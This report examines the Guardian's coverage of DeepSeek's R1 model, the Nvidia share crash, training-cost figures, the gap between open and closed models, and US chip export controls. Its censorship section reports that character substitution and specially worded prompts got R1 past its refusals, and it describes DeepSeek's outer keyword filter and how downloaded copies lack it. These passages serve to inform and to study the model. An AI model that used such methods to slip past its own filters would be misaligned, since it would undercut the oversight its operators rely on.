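# The Guardian's coverage of DeepSeek and the US–China AI race

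## The DeepSeek release and the share crash as the Guardian reported them

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to find patterns in share prices. He reportedly began buying AI chips with the fund's money in 2021, as a hobby, and founded DeepSeek in 2023. On 20 January 2025 the company released R1, a language model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it for free. A week later investors sold off shares in Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, and Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before.

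The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, covered these events mainly in its business and technology pages. Dan Milmo, Amy Hawkins and Robert Booth wrote the print report of the crash, and Donna Lu, a science writer at Guardian Australia, tested the chatbot. The paper states its own opinion in unsigned editorials headed "The Guardian view on ...". John Naughton and Kenan Malik, whose columns are often mistaken for the Guardian's, were writing for the Observer, then its sister paper. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the not-so-Sputnik moment*, dates his Observer column to 2 February.

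### The models and the chips

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts text well. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run the model. In the years after ChatGPT appeared, companies improved their models largely by collecting more data, buying more and better chips and training for longer, according to Leeds University Business School's *DeepSeek*. Nvidia's strongest chip at the time, the Blackwell, cost around $40,000, or $400m for ten thousand, and a developer often needed tens of thousands. Investors had bet that this approach would continue, according to Fortune (2025), and had profited. Nvidia's share price rose about 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee's Reuters report, *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*.

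DeepSeek was already saving compute with V3, the model it published in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, or fragment of text. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, chips with reduced performance that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. The company describes the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which produced 16 attempts at each question. Simple rules scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the working was between the right markers. The training then made attempts that scored above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely. Although DeepSeek showed R1-Zero no examples of good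 reasoning, its working grew longer, it began to go back over its own steps, and its score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of examples written in a conversational style, then trained the model further on both reasoning and general tasks.

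R1's weights are open, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The Guardian, like much of the press, called this "open source", a looser description because DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

The Guardian's *Global tech shares fall as China AI chatbot DeepSeek spooks investors* (2025) reported DeepSeek's claim that R1 beat o1-mini, the smaller version of OpenAI's reasoning model. That comparison somewhat understated R1's performance, since on DeepSeek's own figures R1 also matched the full o1 in mathematics (79.8% against 79.2% on the AIME), though o1 stayed ahead on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%).

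### From the release to the crash

Markets took a week to react, and most investors seem to have noticed DeepSeek's chatbot app before they noticed the paper on R1. DW, the German broadcaster, dates the paper to 20 January, the day of the release. That Wednesday, American AI shares were still rallying on President Trump's announcement of Stargate, a private plan to spend $500bn on AI infrastructure. People had downloaded the app 1.6 million times by 25 January, according to Fortune. Over the weekend it passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's American and British stores.

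On Monday 27 January the Guardian ran one main market story, which it changed 13 times, according to an archive of its versions. The first version covered only Asian and European markets, and reported that Nvidia's Frankfurt-listed shares were down about 7%, without giving the loss in dollars. About two hours later Nvidia, then worth $3.5tn, was down more than 11% in trading before the New York market opened. After it opened, the Guardian reported a fall of 13.6% and a loss of more than $400bn, then in the next paragraph gave Bloomberg's figure of about $465bn. The two figures are consistent, because 13.6% of $3.5tn is about $476bn and "more than $400bn" was a cautious minimum.

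By the afternoon in New York the story had a new headline, taken from an investor's comparison of R1 with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. The Guardian's *‘Sputnik moment’* (2025) put the loss at nearly $600bn and the fall at 17%, which matches the closing figures. Nvidia ended the day down $24.20 at $118.42, just under 17% lower, and Carew and colleagues give the loss as $592.7bn. That was more than double the previous record for a Wall Street company, which Nvidia had set the September before. The Guardian had put the loss at $465bn earlier in the day, before the price fell further, and was already right to call the fall the biggest in US stock market history.

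The other number in that headline, "$1tn wiped off US stocks", referred to the Nasdaq composite index, which had been worth $32.5tn. In the print edition of 28 January, Milmo, Hawkins and Booth (2025), in *US tech stocks in turmoil after Chinese firm unveils AI chatbot*, reported the index down 3.5% in afternoon trading. It closed down 3.1%, and in the late version that NewsDay reposted in Zimbabwe, the loss passed $1tn "at one point". But 3.1% of $32.5tn is still about $1tn, so the headline figure held at the close. Some of the smaller figures are less reliable. The Guardian put Microsoft's loss at $130bn in the early versions, $7bn in the afternoon and around $90bn in print. Microsoft's shares finished 2.1% down, which for a company worth about $3tn is a loss of roughly $60bn to $70bn. The $7bn figure was probably a slip.

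Investors seem to have feared that good AI models would need less computing power, since companies that help supply it fell hardest. The chipmakers Broadcom and Marvell lost 17.4% and 19.1%, Vertiv, which builds data centres, lost 29.9%, and the power company Vistra lost 28.3%. Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, which buy chips, data centres and power, fell much less. It is much less obvious that lower demand for computing power would hurt buyers like these. Even the harm to suppliers was open to dispute on the day. Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, agreed that DeepSeek had sown doubt about the "bigger is better" approach, but expected cheaper AI to mean more use of AI.

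The same Monday, Trump said DeepSeek's arrival should be a "wake-up call" for American companies, as DW reported the next morning in *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). On Tuesday Nvidia was up nearly 6% in Frankfurt, according to Business Day's *China’s DeepSeek shakes up tech sector as AI race hots up* (2025), though technology shares in Europe and Japan kept falling. By the end of the month the press was also reporting that OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models.

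### The $5.6m figure

Much of the alarm rested on one number, the cost of DeepSeek's model, which the Guardian first reported correctly and then attributed to the wrong model. In the second version of the market story, the Guardian wrote that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6m, according to a research paper published in December. This was right, because the December paper is about V3. Two versions later, the Guardian wrote that DeepSeek claimed R1 "cost $5.6m to develop". By the afternoon it had added that experts thought this might be an underestimate, but it still attributed the figure to R1. A later Guardian analysis correctly described the sum as the cost of training a base model.

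The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each trillion tokens of training text took 180,000 chip-hours (one H800 chip running for one hour), so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million. Teaching the model to handle longer documents added 119,000 chip-hours, and the final training that turned it into a usable assistant added 5,000. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576m at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in the same passage that it left out earlier research and the trial runs in which it tested designs and data. The figure also excludes salaries, because it covers only chip rental.

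Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, redid the main part of this calculation and got about $5.3m. It also noted that public discussion of R1 often confused the first, expensive stage of training, which produced V3, with the later reinforcement learning, which produced R1.

The cost of that later stage first became public in September 2025, when Nature published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Its supplement lists 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price of $2 an hour. Most of those hours went to R1-Zero, which used 512 chips for about 198 hours.

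| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328m |
| V3: longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238m |
| V3: final training | 5,000 | $0.010m |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202m |
| Preparing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010m |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082m |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870m |

Attributing V3's cost to R1 made little difference to the figure, which was $5.6m when the two models' reported costs come to just under $5.9m. The words "to develop" were more misleading, because development includes failed runs and earlier, smaller experiments, which neither model's figure covers. Even R1's $294,000 leaves out DeepSeek's preliminary work on a smaller model, which used a different type of chip. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and leave out the base model's cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark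 Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, says beneath its headline that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, and only later explains that this is on top of about $6m for the base model.

The Guardian compared the $5.6m with an estimate from Dario Amodei, co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who in 2024 had put the cost of training advanced models at between $100m and $1bn. That would make DeepSeek about 18 to 180 times cheaper, but the two figures may not cover the same costs. DeepSeek's is the rent on chips for one successful run. The Guardian did not say whether Amodei's included experiments, staff or the purchase of hardware, and his was a range for advanced models in general, not an estimate for a particular rival to R1. It would be fairer to compare one final run with another. The Nature story says rival models are thought to have cost tens of millions of dollars, which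 would make DeepSeek about three to seventeen times cheaper. That is still a large difference, though the estimate for the rivals is loose.

The $5.6m figure did not show how much compute a company must have to match R1, including compute used on failed attempts. This matters for the crash because investors needed that information to estimate future demand for Nvidia's chips.

### Tiananmen, Taiwan and the downloaded copies

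On 28 January the Guardian published *We tried out DeepSeek* (2025), in which Donna Lu asked DeepSeek and the free versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini about subjects that China censors online. DeepSeek gave four of her questions the same stock reply, that the matter was beyond its "current scope". Those questions were about the killings at Tiananmen Square in 1989, the removal of the former president Hu Jintao from a party congress in 2022, the comparison of Xi Jinping with Winnie-the-Pooh, and Hong Kong's Umbrella Revolution. When asked whether Taiwan is a country, the app gave the Chinese government's position in the government's language. It did the same for the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where six jurisdictions have competing claims.

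Lu was fair to DeepSeek in reporting that Gemini also declined the questions about Hu and about Xi and the bear, and that it got a date in Tibetan history wrong. Three days later the Guardian clarified its own note on that date. Malik cites a wider audit by NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, that also found faults in DeepSeek's rivals. DeepSeek's chatbot gave no answer to 53% of questions, against 22% for ten leading chatbots, but made false claims 30% of the time, against 40% for the others. Malik attributes the unanswered questions to censorship, which is probably true of some, though he gives no breakdown by subject.

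Lu found that the app would not discuss Tank Man, the protester who stood in front of the tanks in 1989, but did so readily when asked to replace some letters in its answer with digits. Its answer on the Umbrella Revolution appeared briefly and then vanished, which Lu called an apparent glitch.

It was probably not a glitch. The Guardian also found that downloaded copies of R1 answered more readily than the app, and the supplement to the Nature paper gives a reason. Downloaded copies lack the second layer that DeepSeek's own service has around the model. After each exchange, software in this layer checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to V3 for review against eleven standards, including compliance with local policies, laws and regulations. The service can then retract the answer, which would look exactly like what Lu saw.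 An odd spelling might also get past a keyword list, though DeepSeek has not published the list and was describing the system some months after her test.

The downloaded model is still censored, however. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1 as people run it on their own machines. They collected about 10,030 English prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects that R1 censored but three American models had not objected to. In 97.3% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. In the rest it refused outright, as with a question about Tiananmen Square. The paper's Taiwan example is very close to the answer Lu got from the app, so that answer, unlike the one that vanished, most likely came from the model's weights. Because the researchers kept only prompts that triggered censorship, their collection shows how R1 censors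 but not how often. A specially worded prompt got round the censorship in nearly 98% of the samples, and a user can do the same on a downloaded copy, which has no outer filter.

Later tests by the US government support the view that the bias is in the models. The standards agency NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist party narratives as American models did. In a separate evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, NIST described a later version of R1 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored as R1 in Chinese but relatively open in English, the language of Lu's published questions.

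## What Guardian writers took DeepSeek to mean

Writers for the Guardian and the Observer drew different lessons from R1. John Naughton, the Observer's technology columnist, concluded in early 2025 that China had caught up with the United States and that AI would become a cheap commodity. Robert Booth and Dan Milmo, in a Guardian analysis, considered whether American companies were spending too much. James Vincent, in a Guardian opinion piece, and Kenan Malik, in the Observer, thought the panic revealed more about western anxiety than about China.

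### What the writers argued

A commodity is a product that people buy on price because suppliers' versions are about equally good. Naughton's prediction is most convincing for models with open weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1 and sell access to it, so rival hosts push the price down towards the cost of running the model. A company that wants to charge more needs a better model. How far the prediction holds therefore depends on how far ahead the best closed models (those available only through the developer's own service) stay, and on how much customers will pay for the difference.

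In their analysis of cost, Booth and Milmo quoted Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, who spoke of a "hundredth of the resources". If other companies could save that much, they had planned far more data centres than they needed. The figure was probably too generous to DeepSeek, since comparing one final training run with another suggests a roughly three- to seventeenfold saving. But even a threefold saving would be a reason to reconsider a $500bn building plan, unless the builders had a use for the spare capacity.

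The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment". Malik contrasted the two events. In October 1957 the Soviet Union became the first country to launch a satellite. White House officials worried in a confidential report about the blow to American prestige, and that fear led Washington to reshape its space programme and eventually to the moon landings. R1 was not a first of that kind. Malik judged it no faster or cleverer than ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and just as prone to making things up.

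He argued that the change was economic. A model about as good as the leading ones had cost far less to build, and anyone could have it free. He thought this might let companies from outside America enter the market. It also undermined Silicon Valley's image of AI as almost miraculous, which he thought helped attract investment and political influence. He wrote that if a group at an American university had made R1, people would most likely have celebrated it without the global uproar.

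Malik was less convincing about the technology's prospects. His examples of the industry's "fantasy claims" included the forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, still fall short of much professional work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, and the verdict on whether AI could take over the work was "not yet". But in the following month's issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give an example that would have sounded like hype in early 2025. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users.

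### Had China caught up?

The first objection to Naughton's view was that DeepSeek might have copied OpenAI's work. David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of this too. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. If R1 depended on it, DeepSeek's low costs rested partly on money OpenAI had already spent. It would also be harder to see how DeepSeek could take the lead, because it would need a rival to build a good model first.

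The R1 paper gives some reason to doubt that copying explains R1's reasoning. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics without worked examples, and the rules that scored its answers did not depend on OpenAI. During peer review at Nature, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the base model, V3, would have included some text written by AI. A weaker form of the allegation, that V3's training data included OpenAI's output, is likely true, but it would also be true of most models trained on the recent web.

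The dispute has since spread to other Chinese companies. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, by the commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026), describes renewed accusations in autumn 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI and three American security agencies. Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, and some people took the silence as a confession. In October the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which She Zongming calls a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Moonshot says its previous model, K3, owed its gains to new architecture. The release is evidence against the strongest version of the accusation, but it is less decisive than She Zongming suggests, because Anthropic's defences may not block all distillation and a developer could still train on answers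 it had collected earlier.

Several groups have measured how far this progress has gone. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached a given score on a general index and the release of an open-weight model that matched it. By this method R1 was 130 days behind. Counting back from R1's release on 20 January 2025 gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched the finished o1, released on 5 December, which would make the gap about six weeks.

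The same method can partly test Malik's hypothetical about an American university. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, in July 2024, it was only 71 days behind the best closed models. That was a smaller gap than R1 would have, and no crash followed. This fits Malik's view that DeepSeek's nationality caused much of the alarm. But Meta had trained Llama on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so its success gave investors no reason to expect lower chip sales. The difference in cost could explain the difference in reaction just as well.

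On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days because no better open model came out in that time. Any single figure for the lag therefore depends a good deal on the date of measurement.

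Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models just after a launch can be misleading. In July, for example, Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post report *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks, after new releases from Moonshot and from Alibaba, which owns the newspaper. Raschka puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out. Within about three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models.

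Other measurements mostly give a longer gap. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. They were further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, reported that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

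The size of the gap also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models were about four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and published questions can end up in training data by accident. In the same comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of R1, so "caught up" was easiest to believe when Naughton was writing.

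All these measurements compare open models with closed ones, so they only roughly compare China with the United States. The leading open models are Chinese, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's index. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro from 24 October, eleven days before Moonshot published its weights, which would shorten China's delay at that point to 53 days. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would lengthen the delay.

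None of these measurements puts a Chinese model in the lead. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders for nearly two years, which is better than many people expected before R1, but they have not caught up. They have done this with much less hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which matters for the argument over chip rules.

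The prediction that AI models would become commodities has held up better for older abilities than for new ones. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also found that Chinese models are far cheaper to use. Buyers can now choose largely on price for tasks that the best closed model could already do last summer, but the newest closed models still have an advantage on the hardest tasks.

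### Did cheaper training mean less spending?

The investors who sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025 seem to have assumed that if a good model needed fewer chips, companies would buy fewer chips. But Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Guardian that companies with many chips would use DeepSeek's methods to experiment faster. A developer that can train a model for a tenth of the cost may keep its budget and run ten times as many experiments, or train a much larger one. Total spending falls only if demand for AI grows more slowly than its cost drops.

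Spending went up. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410bn on buildings and equipment in 2025, the year of the crash. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up their plans for 2026 to between $720bn and $740bn, at least three-quarters more. He also calculates that the $210bn they spent in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% of their spending in the whole of 2024, which implies about $250bn for that year. So their spending grew by roughly 64% in 2025 and should grow faster still in 2026. The companies mostly raised their plans as the year went on:

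| Company | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175bn–$185bn | $195bn–$205bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115bn–$135bn | $135bn–$145bn |

In July, Microsoft had planned to spend $175bn. It cut the figure because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, which does not suggest weak demand. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses. But Bogaart and colleagues looked at computing power directly and found that new AI capacity was doubling every nine months.

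Nvidia recovered too. The crash cut its value from about $3.5tn to $2.9tn. By 6 October 2026 its shares were at a record high and the company was worth close to $6tn, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Its shares then fell in November, but on 23 November, after it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, the company gained more value in one day than it had lost in January 2025. *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, puts the gain at more than $950bn. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia adds $1.1 trillion in a single session, a stock market first* (2026) gives a higher figure, taken from a social media post made during the morning's trading. Neither source is ideal, but they agree on the scale. If news about one executive can move Nvidia's value by that much, a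 single day's trading is poor evidence of how much computing power AI will need.

The investors were therefore wrong about the next two years, at least about total demand. Gualtieri's prediction fits what happened much better, although the spending figures don't prove his explanation. The companies might have bought as many chips if DeepSeek had never existed, and nobody can say how much of the new capacity was used for experiments that DeepSeek's methods made possible.

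Booth and Milmo's question about overspending is harder to settle, because companies' spending also rises during a bubble. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in October that five technology companies might spend as much as $828bn in 2026. The spending was reducing their cash flow, and fears that they were buying too much hardware helped to wipe $1tn from the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies. In January 2025, investors had worried instead that AI would need too little hardware.

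There is some evidence against a bubble. Bloomberg noted that Nvidia's valuation was near its lowest in several years even at the record share price, which suggests investors were not paying an unusually high price for its profits. But those profits depend heavily on the same few companies continuing to buy chips. The spending will be worthwhile if customers eventually pay enough for AI services to cover the cost of the data centres. Neither Nvidia's share price nor the size of the building plans shows whether they will.

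### A research result or a contest between states

Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, made a broader criticism of the English-language coverage. In a March 2025 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, she said the headlines were all about China producing something to rival America, or about American chip rules forcing Chinese companies to invent. At the time, DeepSeek's researchers were discussing technical problems on X with people at American companies. Zhou got the sense that they saw R1 as a scientific breakthrough and wanted their peers, in America and elsewhere, to see what they could do.

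She also explained why foreign readers seldom hear this side. Foreign reporters struggle to get visas, and China does not usually allow its citizens to work as correspondents for foreign outlets. Chinese executives avoid the English-language press because they expect it to turn whatever they say into a story about the United States and China.

Zhou gives good evidence that the researchers did not see themselves mainly as competitors of America, although it comes from people who chose to post in public. She did not claim that politics was irrelevant. The researchers' motives also do not determine what R1 meant for other countries, since a government may have good reason to care about a rival's technology even if the people who built it were only curious. The criticism applies better to headlines that attributed a national purpose to DeepSeek than to reporting on the consequences.

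The Guardian put "Sputnik moment" in the headline of its main story on 27 January, then published Vincent's objection to that way of thinking. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek’s AI*, a commentary by a researcher who studies media coverage of new technology, explains why such a headline can matter. Comparisons help readers understand something unfamiliar, but they can also raise hopes or fears beyond what the evidence supports, and early ones can influence policy while the facts are still in dispute. Its example is Dolly the cloned sheep. Soon after she was announced in 1997, many places banned human cloning, although there was no evidence that anyone could do it.

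The commentary also asks whether DeepSeek timed its announcement to follow Trump's $500bn Stargate plan and so show China's superiority. But DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day before Trump announced Stargate.

No study appears to have measured how the Guardian framed DeepSeek, and research on news coverage of AI is thin. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that only 3.2%, about eight, analysed news media. The nearest evidence on the Guardian dates from 2018, when Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of Oxford University examined 760 articles on AI from six British outlets, including the Guardian. They found that nearly 60% were about industry products and announcements. Right-leaning outlets gave more attention to economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones to ethical problems such as discrimination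 and privacy. This pattern suggests that the Guardian would be less likely than right-leaning outlets to run stories about a contest between states, but the study came nearly four years before ChatGPT made AI regular front-page news.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is more recent and covers far more articles, but no British newspaper. It draws on 12,924 articles from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 8,900 were about AI, and the rest served as a comparison. The articles end in September 2024, four months before R1 was released. Piper and Pearman used two language models to identify each story's lesson and whether its tone was positive, neutral or negative. They estimated that 33.1% of the North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% elsewhere. But the share was even higher, at 40.8%, among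 North American articles on other subjects.

North American stories about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but the difference fell to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for the generally negative tone. Much of what looks like a special fear of AI may therefore reflect the negativity of North American news in general. A fair test of the Guardian would likewise compare its articles on DeepSeek with those on other companies that upset the stock market.

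## Whether US chip export controls hold China back

The US government has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. On the day of the crash, the Guardian reported that DeepSeek's success had raised concerns about whether these curbs worked. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the rules might even be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them efficiently. The Guardian also included the opposite view from Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, who pointed to what DeepSeek could do with more compute. On this view, DeepSeek succeeded with chips it already had, and a shortage of chips still limits it.

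### From the H100 to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, which require companies to get a licence to export chips above a set performance. The first version, in October 2022, covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, such as Nvidia's H100. Nvidia then made the H800, which calculated about as fast but had slower links. Slower links hamper training because thousands of chips share the work and constantly swap results. DeepSeek partly made up for this by arranging V3's training so that its chips kept calculating while data was in transit.

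In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed as a test and judged chips mainly on computing power, which ruled out the H800 too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculates much more slowly but has strong memory. According to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, this makes it poor for training large models but good for inference (running a finished model for users). Reasoning models such as R1 need a lot of inference because they write out long chains of reasoning.

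| Chip | Compared with the H100 | Sales to China under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | | None since October 2022 |
| H800 | Similar speed, slower links | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Much slower, strong memory | Legal until April 2025; under licence since August 2025 |
| H200 | Similar speed, more memory | None until December 2025; licences case by case since January 2026 |

By 2025 the export controls had become part of a trade dispute. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 chip needed an export licence, the same day that it raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. It reversed the licence decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested that the reversal was a concession in return for rare earth magnets, which China had been withholding. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had told the Senate there would be no such trade.

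### Whom the Guardian quoted

The Guardian reported each of these decisions mainly as business or political news. *Nvidia Expects to Take $5.5 Billion Hit* (2025) led with the cost of the April ban to the company. In July, *Trump permits Nvidia to sell advanced chips in China, CEO says* (2025) quoted only Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. It gave the industry's argument that the limits hurt American companies and could push other countries towards Chinese AI, and covered Washington's worry about military use in one sentence. It also cited DeepSeek as a reason to worry about what China might do with advanced chips, whereas in January the Guardian had cited DeepSeek as a reason to doubt that withholding chips worked.

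The Guardian's August story, *Nvidia and AMD agree to pay 15% of China chip sale revenues* (2025), quoted more critics. Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China, in return for licences. Peter Harrell, a former Biden White House official, objected that the US constitution forbids export taxes. Ilaria Carrozza of the Peace Research Institute Oslo told the paper that the controls would lose credibility if companies could pay to get round them. Washington had been lobbying European and Asian governments to adopt similar restrictions, so it could lose their cooperation as a result. Nvidia, however, said it hoped the rules would let America compete, and Lutnick had called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best chip".

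Trump approved the much more powerful H200 in December, with the US government taking 25%. The Guardian's *Trump Clears Way for Nvidia to Sell Powerful AI Chips to China* (2025) quoted Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that the chips could power China's "surveillance, censorship and military applications". Nvidia called the decision a "thoughtful balance". The Guardian also quoted Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who had told the state-run Global Times that years of American curbs had given China's chip industry a rare chance to catch up.

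The August and December stories were balanced on the politics. But none of the Guardian's three stories from July to December quoted an independent expert on how much more AI Chinese companies could train or run with these chips, even though the case for or against selling them depends heavily on that.

### What happened to the H200s

BIS began considering H200 applications individually in January 2026, and Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips travel from the factory in Taiwan through the United States, which charges a 25% import tariff on them. Taxing imports may have been a way to avoid the constitutional problem Harrell had raised.

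Beijing then held up imports. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s arrived in August under China's own case-by-case import licences. The US was thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

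The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4bn of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. If those sales included all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, Nvidia would have received at most $4,000 for each on average. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the 600,000 figure is too high. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

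### The case for strict controls and the case against

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for strict controls in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, within days of the crash. Like the analyst Mike Gualtieri, he expected companies to put the savings from cheaper training into better models rather than buy fewer chips. He thought that building AI that outperforms almost all people at almost everything, perhaps by 2026 or 2027, would take millions of chips, and that smugglers might move tens of thousands but could hardly hide millions. So even if the controls failed to prevent one good model, they could still keep China from matching the United States later. Amodei thought some of DeepSeek's chips were bought before a ban, some were still legal and some were probably smuggled. He took this as a sign that the controls were partly working, since without them DeepSeek would have bought only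 the best chips.

*DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, a round-up of reactions to R1, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also still expected very large and expensive training runs. Companies' spending since then has proved both men right. Anthropic does compete with Chinese developers, so it would gain from rules that hold them back.

Huang, whose company gains from selling to China, argued that the controls created the rival they were supposed to prevent. *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (Oelofse, 2025) reported that he had called the controls "a failure" because Chinese companies were turning to local technology. In October 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He also pointed out that half of the world's AI researchers are in China. American technology remains the standard if they work with Nvidia's chips and software, but if they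 cannot, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, gains the customers and experience it needs to improve and sell abroad. In April 2026 he said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

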